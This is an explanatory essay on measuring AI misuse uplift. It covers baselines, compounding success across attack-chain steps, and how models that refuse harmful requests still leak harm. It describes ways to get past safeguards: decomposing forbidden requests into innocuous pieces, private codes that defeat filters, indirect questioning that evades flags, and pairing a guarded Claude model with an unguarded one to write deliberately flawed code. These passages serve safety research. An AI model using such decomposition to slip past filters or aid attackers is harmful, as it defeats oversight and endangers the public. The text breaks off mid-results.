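# How small amounts of help from language models can add up to harm

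## What counts as small uplift, and compared with what?

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a language model than with the resources that person would otherwise have. Researchers use the word mainly when they study whether chatbots and similar systems make people better at fraud, breaking into computers, or producing chemical and biological weapons. A language model is a program that answers questions and writes prose or computer code on request. Its help with a harmful project can be slight at every step, which makes that help hard to measure.

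As a harmless example, someone who has never organised a sporting event wants to put on a charity half-marathon. She needs a road closure, a measured route, insurance, first-aid cover and a rota for sixty volunteers. A chatbot drafts her letter to the council, explains an exclusion in the insurance policy and finds the broken formula in the rota. She could have done any of this more slowly on her own, or by asking a friend. Nobody reading the exchanges would pick out one that made the race happen. But a first-time organiser can easily give up over a tedious task, and with the chatbot's help she may hold the race in a year when she otherwise would not have.

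Safety researchers worry about the same pattern in fraud and network intrusion. No single contribution looks decisive, but the total may matter because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each step.

Security specialists use the term "attack chain" for the ordered steps that must all succeed for a harmful plan to work. Many requests for help with these steps are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and might also help terrorists develop toxins. Developers train models to decline requests that look harmful, which is known as refusal, but a request to repair a spreadsheet gives a model little reason to refuse. A chatbot only returns text, while an agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over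 many steps, such as opening files, running code, reading the result and trying again.

### Difference and ratio

If p₀ is the chance of success without the model and p₁ is the chance with it, absolute uplift is the difference, p₁ − p₀, and relative uplift is the ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀. The two measures can rank the same cases in opposite orders.

| Without the model | With the model | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
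|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.009 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 51% | 1 | 1.02 | 10 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 1.2 | 100 |

Going from 1% to 2% doubles the success rate and going from 50% to 51% barely changes it, but both add ten successes per thousand attempts. The tenfold gain at the top of the table adds almost no successes.

The expected added harm is the difference in success rates multiplied by the number of people who try and the damage each success does. One extra success in a hundred attempts is a nuisance if success means a stolen streaming password, but a catastrophe if it means an epidemic. So neither the ratio of success rates nor the difference between them is enough to tell whether an uplift is small.

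Published work mostly reports uplift as a ratio. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose U = HAI ÷ H, the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. They favor this ratio because it has no units and so allows comparison across tasks. But performance is usually measured by a score, and a plan that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as likely to work. Of the nine entries in their table of public studies on harmful tasks, only one lists plain completion of the task as its criterion. The rest use measures such as accuracy or a mark for a written plan.

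The ratio also breaks down when H is zero, because U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a flag for a novel capability, meaning that someone who could not do the task at all now can, and they would give such cases the closest scrutiny. The distinction between being unable and able is real, but U is infinite whether the person now succeeds one time in two or one time in a million. A small trial also cannot establish that H is zero. If the true unaided success rate were 26%, a control group of ten would still record no successes about one time in twenty.

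Leading organisations also use the word "uplift" differently, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) shows. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift to real-world harm by bad actors, and Anthropic does much the same for weapons risks, though without defining a method. OpenAI has used the word for changes between versions of a model, which don't involve human performance. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term a misnomer because it presupposes improvement, while some trials find that access to a model brings no gain.

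### The choice of baseline

Both formulas need a baseline, which is a figure for how well the person would have done without the model's help. The choice of baseline largely determines how much uplift is measured.

How much uplift a model gives depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an amateur using a new model completes some task 20% of the time. With no help he would manage 2%, so the model multiplies his chances by ten. With a web search he would manage 10%, so the model only doubles them. Last year's model would have taken him to 18%. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, might also get him to 20% once someone has removed its safeguards, in which case the new model adds nothing. A human expert willing to do the task for him would succeed 60% of the time, so the model is a poor substitute for one.

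Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and models already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea into the AI debate in its present form. It examines the risk that openly released models add compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Under its framework, an analyst names the threat and the attacker's resources, describes the existing risk and defences, and only then looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and identifies the underlying assumptions. The baseline should include existing defences because they also limit the harm from new tools. Email filters, for example, catch scam messages whether a person or a program wrote them.

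Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because the models let non-experts make images that had taken skill with image-editing software. Both judgements concerned the models of early 2024, and the cybersecurity one in particular depends on how capable the models are. Their criticism of the literature is less dated. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined left the analysis incomplete, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and models.

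In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students got a chatbot to name several pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and the result reached policymakers and the press. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out that the exercise never tested whether the chatbot beat a search engine, and that later studies that made such a comparison had less clear-cut results. The paper adds that the right comparison depends on the concern. Someone worried about a model that carries out cyberattacks by itself should compare it with human experts, while someone worried about its help with one narrow technique should compare it with the specialised software that attackers already use for that technique.

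The baseline can also change as new models are released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, roughly the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. If each of ten successive releases raised an attacker's chances by 10% relative to the previous release, each would look harmless compared with its predecessor, but together they would multiply the chances by about 2.6. Only a comparison with the pre-AI baseline would show the full increase. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with its rivals is informative, but calls it a slippery slope to base open-weight releases on comparisons with the developer's own previous model.

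Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, still consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure, and one that is easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and offer little data. They object to using a competitor's model as the baseline, which several developers' safety policies allow as a reason to relax safeguards. A post-AI baseline isolates what one release changes, while a pre-AI baseline shows how much the whole technology has increased an attacker's capabilities since 2023. A developer who reports only the post-AI figure therefore omits the accumulated total.

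The pre-AI figure is getting harder to obtain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that an "internet only" control group may still get help from AI, because search engines now have it built in and participants can use commercial chatbots after hours. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had a related problem when it studied how AI affects programmers' productivity. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed had held back some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. AI presumably helps most with those tasks, so METR thinks its estimate is probably too low.

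### Kinds of help and kinds of user

Safety tests have examined information more than any other form of help, and it is often the easiest form to find elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that lack of information is the main obstacle to a biological attack. A model can also troubleshoot, suggesting what to try next when someone already has instructions but something has gone wrong. A search engine does this badly when the fault is specific to one person's set-up. A model can also produce finished work, such as a translated letter or a working script. The user then needs no skill in producing it, but may need some to notice that it is wrong. An agent can also carry out the steps in software for the user.

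The last form of uplift is saved time and money. A user who can do everything unaided may still gain if a model lets him make thirty attempts in a month instead of three. His chance of success per attempt may not change, and a test that measures only that chance would then show zero uplift. Goldstein and Sastry count cost, reliability and ease of use as part of a model's value to a bad actor. They cite a cost model of propaganda campaigns in which the saving depended on how much of the language model's output was usable and how likely the operation was to be discovered.

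Which form of help benefits people most depends on what they lack. Novices lack knowledge and the experience to recover from mistakes, so explanations and troubleshooting may help them most. There is some evidence for this from ordinary work. *The AI Pyramid* (2026) cites research in which AI assistance raised customer-support agents' productivity by 15% on average and by 30% among novices. Support calls are short and repetitive, however, and agents soon learn whether an answer worked. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that results from benign tasks do not carry over easily to malicious ones, where the goal is adversarial and the concern is the most determined user rather than the typical one.

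A language model mostly saves a skilled individual time or fills a gap outside his speciality, as when a competent programmer needs a persuasive email in a language he doesn't speak. Well-funded groups can already hire a translator. Kapoor and colleagues note that sophisticated attackers were using automated tools to find software flaws before language models existed. Such groups would probably gain scale and lower costs. Because their baseline is already high, even a ratio close to 1 can mean a large number of additional successes.

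Group uplift is also the least studied kind. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats it as a separate question that matters for any threat involving an organisation, but predicts that most trials will recruit college students. Such trials are relevant to motivated beginners but provide little evidence about a state programme.

### Harmful text and harmful ability

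Most safety testing involves asking a model dangerous questions or attacking its safeguards (red-teaming), and recording whether it produces anything harmful. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that this measures the wrong thing, because red-teaming usually stops once harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could use it. They want researchers to measure harmful capability uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable.

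How harmful a model's output looks does not always match how much it helps someone do harm. A model may print an alarming passage that is already on Wikipedia, and output tests will flag it even if the reader has no laboratory or training and is no more capable than before. The same tests will miss a model that repairs a script and tidies a list of addresses for a fraudster, because it can do both without writing a sentence that a reviewer would mark as harmful.

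To measure ability, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition is important because it shows whether people improve on what the model can do by itself. Suppose people alone score 20 on some task, the model alone 60, and people with the model 55. Uplift is 55/20, or 2.75, which is large. But people with the model do worse than the model alone, so they are mostly relaying its work and making it slightly worse. An agent that doesn't need a person to relay its work might then be the greater concern.

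The proposal has drawbacks. Ethics rules out having volunteers attempt the real harmful task, so researchers must use a safe stand-in whose link to the real task is uncertain. Human trials take months, and models change faster than that. One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people conflate how well users do with a model today with how well they will do after a few years of practice. Release decisions often depend on the second. A trial also cannot show whether anyone will attempt the harmful task. Goldstein and Sastry therefore distinguish three questions: whether a system can serve a malicious use, how well it does so, and whether people are using it that way.

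Small uplift is also hard to detect statistically. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to make a trial large enough to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and they give a ratio of 5 as an example. At the 95% power they recommend, the usual formula for comparing two proportions requires roughly 30 people per group to detect a rise from 10% to 50%, but about 1,100 per group to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in total.

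## How can small gains at each step add up?

A rise from 10% to 15% on one task is hard to detect in a trial and easy to dismiss. It matters more if something similar happens at every step of an attack chain. Suppose that a plan has n steps, that all of them must succeed, and that the outcome of one step gives no information about the outcome of any other. End-to-end success, meaning completion of the whole chain, then has the probability

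P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ is the chance of getting through step one, p₂ the chance of getting through step two, and so on.

If a plan requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole plan works 0.5⁵ of the time, or 3.1%. A model that raises each step's chance to 55% raises the plan's chance to 0.55⁵, or 5.0%. Each step is then 1.1 times as likely to succeed, and the whole plan is 1.1⁵, or about 1.61, times as likely.

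When a plan has more steps, the same help multiplies its success rate by a larger factor but adds fewer successes. It multiplies the success rate of a ten-step plan by 2.6, from 0.10% to 0.25%, and that of a twenty-step plan by 6.7, from about one in a million to about six in a million.

Long chains of steps are realistic only when each step is already reliable, and at that point a small gain in reliability makes much longer chains feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the product rule to calculate how many steps someone can complete before the chance of a flawless run drops to a chosen level s. If every step has the same chance p of success, the answer is roughly ln(s) ÷ ln(p). For a 50% chance of a flawless run, a step accuracy of 98% allows about 34 steps and 99% allows about 69. That gain of one percentage point doubles the length of the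 feasible task, whereas going from 50% to 55% raises it only from 1 step to about 1.2.

### The O-ring theory

Economists have used the same product for decades. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other parts. He wanted to explain why small differences in skill between workers seem to go with enormous differences in output between countries. In his model a product needs n tasks, and expected output is

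E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

Here k is capital, the exponent α sets how much capital matters, and B is output per worker when there is one unit of capital and nobody makes a mistake. Each q is the average share of the product's value that survives one worker's task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent.

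Tasks of this kind are complementary, meaning that good work on one adds more when the others are also done well. In Kremer's example, halving the quality of two tasks cuts both output and the gain from improving any other task by 75%. Similarly, if a model's help raises the chance of success at one of five steps from 50% to 55%, the chance of completing all five rises by 0.3 percentage points when the other four stand at 50% each, but by 3.3 points when they stand at 90%. The overall chance is multiplied by 1.1 in both cases. A novice may gain more on any single step, but a person who is already competent at the rest of the plan gets about ten times as many extra successes from the same gain.

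Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality within one chain, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good chef. But a firm can run the whole process as many times as it likes. So for a harmful plan, adding more equally unskilled helpers may not get anyone past a hard step, but making more attempts at the whole plan may.

His paper also contains a warning about how steps are counted. If a waiter's job counts as one task, its q might be 0.97. If the same job is split into orders, service and payment, it becomes three tasks at about 0.99 each. An analyst who assumes that a model improves "each step" by 10% will get a gain of 1.1 from the first description and 1.33 from the second. (A waiter this reliable can't improve by 10%, but a harder task would leave room for such a gain.) A figure like 1.61 is therefore meaningful only if the five steps are separate places where a plan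 can fail and the model helps at each of them.

### Uneven steps

Real steps differ in difficulty, and two plans with nearly the same overall chance can respond very differently to help.

| Chances without the model | What the model changes | New total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 50% (total 3.1%) | All five rise to 55% | 5.0% | 1.61 |
| Five steps at 50% (total 3.1%) | Four rise to 55%, one gets no help | 4.6% | 1.46 |
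| Four steps at 90%, one at 5% (total 3.3%) | The four easy steps rise to 95% | 4.1% | 1.24 |
| Four steps at 90%, one at 5% (total 3.3%) | The four easy steps rise to 100% | 5.0% | 1.52 |
| Four steps at 90%, one at 5% (total 3.3%) | The hard step rises to 10% | 6.6% | 2.00 |

When all steps are equally hard, leaving one without help reduces the overall gain relatively little. In the uneven plan, the 5% step is a bottleneck, a step whose difficulty limits the success of the whole chain. Even perfect help with every other step can't raise the overall chance of success above 5%. Raising the bottleneck from 5% to 10% doubles that overall chance. If the chance of success at the bottleneck is zero, help with the other steps has no effect on the overall chance.

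A step that already has a 98% chance of success can improve by a factor of 1.02 at most, so help with it makes little difference unless the plan contains dozens of such steps. An uplift figure that averages over tasks can therefore be misleading. A model may do very well on the parts of a plan that most people could already manage, and the average will look good even though the chance of completing the whole plan has barely changed.

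*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a working paper on economic growth, describes weak links similarly: when inputs are complementary, a problem at any point in a production chain can cut output substantially. The product rule is stricter than the proverb about the weakest link, because every step below 100%, not just the worst one, lowers the product.

### Steps that depend on one another

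The assumption that steps succeed or fail independently is harder to defend. Someone who is careful at one step is probably careful at the next, and misunderstanding the whole project will cause failures at several steps.

Suppose half of the people who try a five-step plan have a 90% chance of passing each step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each step is 50%, as before, but the overall success rate is 29.5% instead of 3.1%, because nearly all the successes come from the capable half. If a model adds five percentage points to everyone's chance at every step, the average again rises to 55%, and the overall rate rises to 38.7%, a ratio of 1.31 to the baseline. In the extreme case, where each person either passes every step or fails every step, the overall rate rises only from 50% to 55%, because nothing compounds. An analyst who multiplies average step rates from a mixed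 group will therefore underestimate the baseline and overestimate the ratio.

The product rule can still hold when steps depend on each other, provided p₂ is the chance of passing step two *given that step one succeeded*. That chance is hard to measure. If a test gives every participant a correct starting point for step two, it misses any hidden flaw that would have carried over from a real first step, so multiplying the results makes the plan look easier than it is.

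Sinha and colleagues tested language models over many steps by giving each one a list of words with a number attached to each, naming one word per turn, and asking for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best model's chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The researchers then altered the history that the models saw. When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone accounted for some of the decline. When they inserted wrong totals, accuracy fell further, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this further drop.

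Earlier mistakes lower the chance of recovering, which matters in any project where a person can go back and fix things. They can't lower the chance of a flawless run, since a flawless run has no mistakes. The product rule leaves out recovery. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's study of how long a task AI agents can manage, compared transcripts of failed runs and found that a newer model was much better than an older one at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them. As that ability improves, a calculation in which any error ends the project will increasingly underestimate what agents can do.

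METR's data have also led to disagreement about whether the risk of failure stays constant through a long task. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the risk of failure is constant for each minute of that time. The product rule then applies to minutes as it does to steps, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. If the risk is constant, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long.

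Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after a new analysis of the data suggested that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. But a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant rate, can produce the same pattern, as Ord's earlier paper had noted in a footnote. If an agent has a 90% chance of success per hour on half of all tasks and 10% on the rest, it succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate would give 25% for the two-hour tasks.

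Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length, of the kind METR fits, can't rule out a risk of failure that rises as a task goes on. He therefore looks at repeated runs of the same task and measures how often two runs both succeed. The statistical interval didn't point clearly to a falling risk for any model. It pointed to a rising risk for the five strongest models in METR's older data release, but that result weakened in the newer release and disappeared there when he kept only tasks that people had been timed on. His method also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. The product rule is therefore a fair starting point for long tasks, but nobody has yet established in which direction it errs.

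### The MOCET score

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, apply the product rule to dangerous model output. Their score estimates the expected casualties from an incident in which someone follows a model's written instructions. The method splits the instructions into steps and treats each as a separate trial that either succeeds or fails. A program estimates each step's chance of success from the outcomes of the 20 most similar entries in a reference set. The method then multiplies these chances and weights the result by the harm past attacks caused.

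Kim and Potluri call the method robust because a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the result by only about 1%. Their derivation supports a narrower claim. It replaces the step probabilities with their average, and most of the error cancels because the deviations above and below the average sum to zero. This works only if the average itself is right. If every estimate is 10% too high, the errors compound as uplift does, and the final figure is 61% too high for five steps and almost seven times the correct value for twenty. Even when the deviations cancel on average, deviations of 10% at each step cause an error of about 10% over twenty steps.

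A shared error of this kind is quite likely, because the same program makes all the estimates from the same reference material. Kim and Potluri checked that the program scores correct answers higher than incorrect ones on exam-style benchmarks, but this doesn't show that a person could carry out a step in practice. They also compared the method's overall estimates with those of two annotators with doctoral-level training. In one case the figures were close, at 0.8% and 0.5%. In the other, the annotators' estimate was about fourteen times the method's, at 16.5% compared with 1.2%.

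The paper acknowledges that its method assumes a user who can't check facts, ask follow-up questions or choose among several answers, and that it takes correct information to be enough. The first assumption makes the method understate the danger, and the second makes it overstate the danger. Kim and Potluri suggest reading the score as an order of magnitude and using it mainly to compare safety measures. That use is easier to defend, because an error that affects both sides of a comparison distorts the result less. Analysts who don't want to assume that the steps are independent can use Bayesian networks, as some models of cyber risk do, so that the outcome of one step changes the odds at another.

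### Repeated attempts

A 3.1% chance is poor odds for one try, but many harmful projects allow more than one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

because (1 − q)ᵏ is the chance that all of them fail. For the five-step plan this gives:

| Attempts | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
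|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 5.0% | 1.61 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 14.7% | 22.8% | 1.55 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 47.0% | 64.4% | 1.37 | 17.4 |
| 100 | 95.8% | 99.4% | 1.04 | 3.6 |

Over twenty attempts, the ratio between the chances of success with and without help falls from 1.61 to 1.37, while the absolute gap between them grows ninefold. The gap is widest at about 24 attempts and then shrinks toward zero, because a person who can keep trying forever will eventually succeed with or without help. Persistence can also substitute for help, since about 33 unaided attempts give the same chance of success as 20 aided ones.

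Few attackers can keep trying forever. If each failed attempt carries a 10% chance of being caught and stopped, an attacker who never gives up has a 24% chance of eventually succeeding without the model and a 35% chance with it. The success rate per attempt therefore still matters when failure can lead to detection or has other serious consequences.

The chance of success also depends on whether a failure sends the person back to the beginning. Kremer describes production in stages, where workers notice a defect and stop before they waste more effort on the item. If someone can see that a step has failed and retry it once, each step's chance of success rises from 50% to 75%, and the five-step plan works 23.7% of the time. Two attempts at the whole plan, without such checking, give only a 6.2% chance of success. In this example, a model that only helped people identify failed steps so they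 could retry them would do far more than one that raised every step to 55%, which is a good reason to take troubleshooting seriously as a form of uplift.

However, the formula overstates the gain from repeated attempts when they share a cause of failure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's records of AI agents that had tried the same task several times. If the runs had been independent, with success rates set by task length, about 60% of these sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. An agent that has failed a task is likely to fail it again, so twenty runs are less likely to include a success than twenty independent tries would be.

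*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected formula. When the chance p of success per attempt varies from problem to problem, the success rate after k attempts is 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ], where E is the average over all problems. If one would-be attacker in eight has a 25% chance per attempt and the other seven have none, the average chance is 3.1%, as in the five-step plan. But after twenty attempts each, only 12.5% of them will have succeeded, not 47%, and further attempts add almost nothing, because each failure is evidence that the problem is a hard one.

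Meir and colleagues prove that, with a fixed budget of attempts and many problems to choose from, the best policy is to move to another problem after every failure and come back later. They confirmed the advantage on programming, mathematics and reasoning tests. Bulk fraud already works this way, because a scammer who gets no reply writes to somebody else. A person fixed on one plan with one bottleneck can't switch to another problem, so they do face diminishing returns from repeated attempts.

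### Four routes to greater harm

More attempts and a better chance per attempt are two of the routes by which help can accumulate. A model may also enable people to try who otherwise would not have, and it may increase the damage that each success does. For harms that can happen again and again,

expected harm = people who try × attempts per person × chance of success per attempt × average harm per success

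The table of repeated attempts shows only the chance of at least one success. This formula counts every success, so the ratio doesn't shrink as attempts increase. Twenty attempts at the five-step plan yield an average of 0.63 successes without the model and 1.01 with it, still a factor of 1.61. Counting every success suits theft or fraud, where a second victim is as bad as the first. The chance of at least one success is the better measure for a single target that an attacker can destroy only once.

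Modest increases in several factors multiply together. If a model raises the number of people who try by 20%, the number of attempts per person by 30%, the success rate by 10% and the harm per success by 5%, expected harm rises by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.1 × 1.05, or 1.80. None of the four increases would look alarming in a report, and a trial that measured only success per attempt would show only the 10% increase.

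The forms of help correspond loosely to these factors. Explanations and troubleshooting mostly raise the chance of success. Saved time allows more attempts. Finished work may let someone without the skill get started, and a translated letter may also reach wealthier victims.

The factors can work against one another, though. The newcomers a model brings in will often be less skilled than the people already trying. If 100 skilled attackers succeed 10% of the time and 900 novices with a 0.5% success rate join them, the number of attackers grows tenfold, but the number of successes rises only from 10 to 14.5. An attacker who makes more attempts may also take less care over each, and more attempts give defenders more chances to notice. Multiplying the four changes gives the right result only if the estimates already include the changes' effects on one another.

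The yearly version of Kim and Potluri's score has part of this structure. It multiplies the expected harm per incident by a rate of attempts, which they take from past crime statistics. Because that rate is fixed, the score leaves out any increase in attempts that a model causes, whether more people try or the same people try more often.

### When gains compound, add or disappear

Small gains compound when a model helps with most of the essential steps, including the hardest, and when those steps have room to improve and fail for separate reasons. Under those conditions, a 10% relative increase in the chance of success at each of five steps can raise the whole plan's chance of success by 61%. These conditions are hard to meet, and a plan doesn't meet them if it has even one physical or social obstacle that a chatbot can't help overcome.

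Savings of time and money add across steps rather than multiply. If each of five steps takes two days and a model makes each 10% quicker, the project takes nine days instead of ten. The total saving is 10%, however many steps there are. Harm from separate activities adds in the same way. A fraudster who runs five unrelated scams and earns 10% more from each earns 10% more altogether. Saving time can still multiply other gains by allowing more attempts. In this example, a person with 90 days can now make ten attempts instead of nine.

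Gains at individual steps disappear when a necessary step remains impossible, when the people who get help could already do the step without it, or when they could easily have retried until they succeeded. They can also disappear when a step takes longer than people are willing to wait. In one laboratory trial, AI help on individual steps did not raise the rate at which people completed the whole task.

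## How can models that refuse harmful requests still contribute to harm?

Developers rely on refusals to withhold harmful help, but each refusal is a decision about one request. A model can therefore give several answers that are acceptable individually but dangerous in combination. Isaac Asimov used this loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to injure people. Several robots together poison someone by each performing an act that seems innocent.

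How much this matters depends on whether the separate answers give a person anything he lacked and whether he can combine them.

### Checking one output at a time

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *LLM Censorship* what a filter on a model's output can achieve in principle. They define a filter as a mechanism that passes a permitted output unchanged and replaces any other with a permitted one, such as a refusal. Some filters look for particular words, but many use another language model to try to judge meaning.

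Judging the meaning of a model's output is especially hard when the output is a program. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it behaves in a forbidden way. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real machines. Antivirus software has the same limitation, and people still find it useful. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that if a user can get a model to answer in a private code, a filter that doesn't know the code must allow either everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes, which the models of 2023 often couldn't do.

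Their argument about combination needs neither codes nor theorems. They write a forbidden output w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a piece and S is the structure that joins the pieces. Every piece may be harmless and useful to honest people. If a user asks for the pieces in separate conversations, the filter sees one e at a time and never sees S, which may exist only in the user's head. A more accurate filter of the same kind wouldn't help, because the information it needs isn't in the text it checks.

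But the user has to know S and which pieces to ask for. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet can in principle spell out any forbidden text, but only for a user who already knows that text and so learns nothing. A guarded model, meaning one that refuses harmful requests, can therefore help a great deal when the pieces are the hard part, but very little when the hard part is fitting them together. This favours users with some skill, who know what the finished thing should look like. Glukhov and colleagues say that analysts would have to judge the practical risk case by case.

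Later papers have turned the argument into formal proofs. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone. The proof assumes only that some pair of abilities together produces a third. If the third is forbidden and each agent has one of the pair, the agents can reach it only by combining their abilities. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents described as computer programs, and *Runaway Reaction* (2026) does so for the add-on skills that some agents load. These proofs establish that combining safe parts doesn't guarantee a safe system, but only experiments can determine how often such combinations are dangerous.

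### Measuring what permitted answers reveal

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring how much closer an attacker gets to a forbidden answer by reading a set of permitted ones. If p₀ is the probability he gave to the correct answer beforehand and p₁ the probability he gives it afterwards, then

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ ÷ p₀)

Here p₀ is the attacker's baseline, so someone who already knew the answer scores zero. The logarithm depends only on the ratio, so on its own it would be the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%. When the natural logarithm is multiplied by p₁, the small rise scores 0.02 and the large one 1.98.

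In one experiment, a small language model acted as the attacker and questioned a larger one, while a filter checked both the questions and the answers. The attacker had to answer multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and the filter had flagged every one of them as unsafe. Leakage was scored on a scale where going from a one-in-four guess to certainty counts as 1.39. When the attacker asked only indirect questions and combined the replies, average leakage in biology was 0.95 for one attacker model and 0.59 for another. A conventional jailbreak, which tries to get the guarded model to answer outright, gave 0.43 and 0.28.

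The indirect questions also set off the filter less often. In biology, with the first attacker model, they triggered an average of 0.34 flags in a typical attack of six exchanges, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. The chemistry results differed in the same direction, but for one of the two attackers the difference in leakage could easily be due to chance.

These figures are weak evidence of how much a model would help a person, since picking the right option on an exam question is much easier than using the answer. The baseline was also low, because it came from a small model relying on its existing training, without a web search.

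The same paper derives how much usefulness is lost by preventing such leaks. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, then k answers leak at most k × ε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. A provider must therefore make ε very small to keep the total down. One way is to return the model's answer only some of the time and a blank otherwise. The chance of a real answer is ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing exchange possible. For example, if a provider allows a total leakage of 1 over 20 independent answers, or 0.05 each, and the most revealing answer would leak 0.5, the provider must return a blank nine times in ten. An honest user then loses nine-tenths of the value of any exchange where this method is used.

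Glukhov and colleagues prove a looser limit for every mechanism that bounds leakage in this way. Honest users can still learn a lot if their questions have little to do with the dangerous one, so a vaccine researcher would lose far more than someone organising a volunteer rota.

The approach comes from privacy research. Organisations used to remove the names from data about people before publishing it and assume this was enough, but researchers still identified individuals by combining the remaining details with other sources. Differential privacy, the mathematical response, adds noise so that no single person's record changes a published statistic much. A statistician can tolerate noise in an average, but a programmer with a bug needs a particular answer. A provider would also have to know what every possible attacker already believes and how much the worst question could reveal. Nobody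 can work that out for a general-purpose chatbot, so the result is more useful as evidence that a trade-off exists than as a design for a product.

### Combining a guarded model with an unguarded one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tests whether several models used together produce harmful output more often than any of them does alone. The most capable models usually refuse harmful requests, while many open-weight models comply but are less capable, so either kind can look safe when tested alone.

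Their formal threat model describes a person with access to a set of models. At each turn, he can see all the earlier replies, chooses a model and sends it a request. He succeeds if any output meets a fixed criterion for harm, and fails if none does within a set number of turns. He doesn't need to break any model's safeguards to succeed.

A person who could produce the harmful output himself gains nothing under this definition. Jones and colleagues therefore assume the user is limited in some way, and give two cases. He may want to automate the work and so have to fix a strategy in advance, or the task may be one that no human can do. Their experiments are mainly about automation.

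In the main experiment, the researchers asked for code that did a specified job but contained a deliberate security flaw. They used 300 test cases, made from 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. They paired each of three guarded models, all versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, with each of five weaker open-weight models. For comparison, they gave the whole task to one model in a single request, and also had one model do all the parts in turn. The second comparison separated the effect of using two models from the effect of splitting the task. GPT-4, which had no other role, judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw.

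The results with Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the guarded models, were as follows. Opus alone scored 0% in both comparisons.

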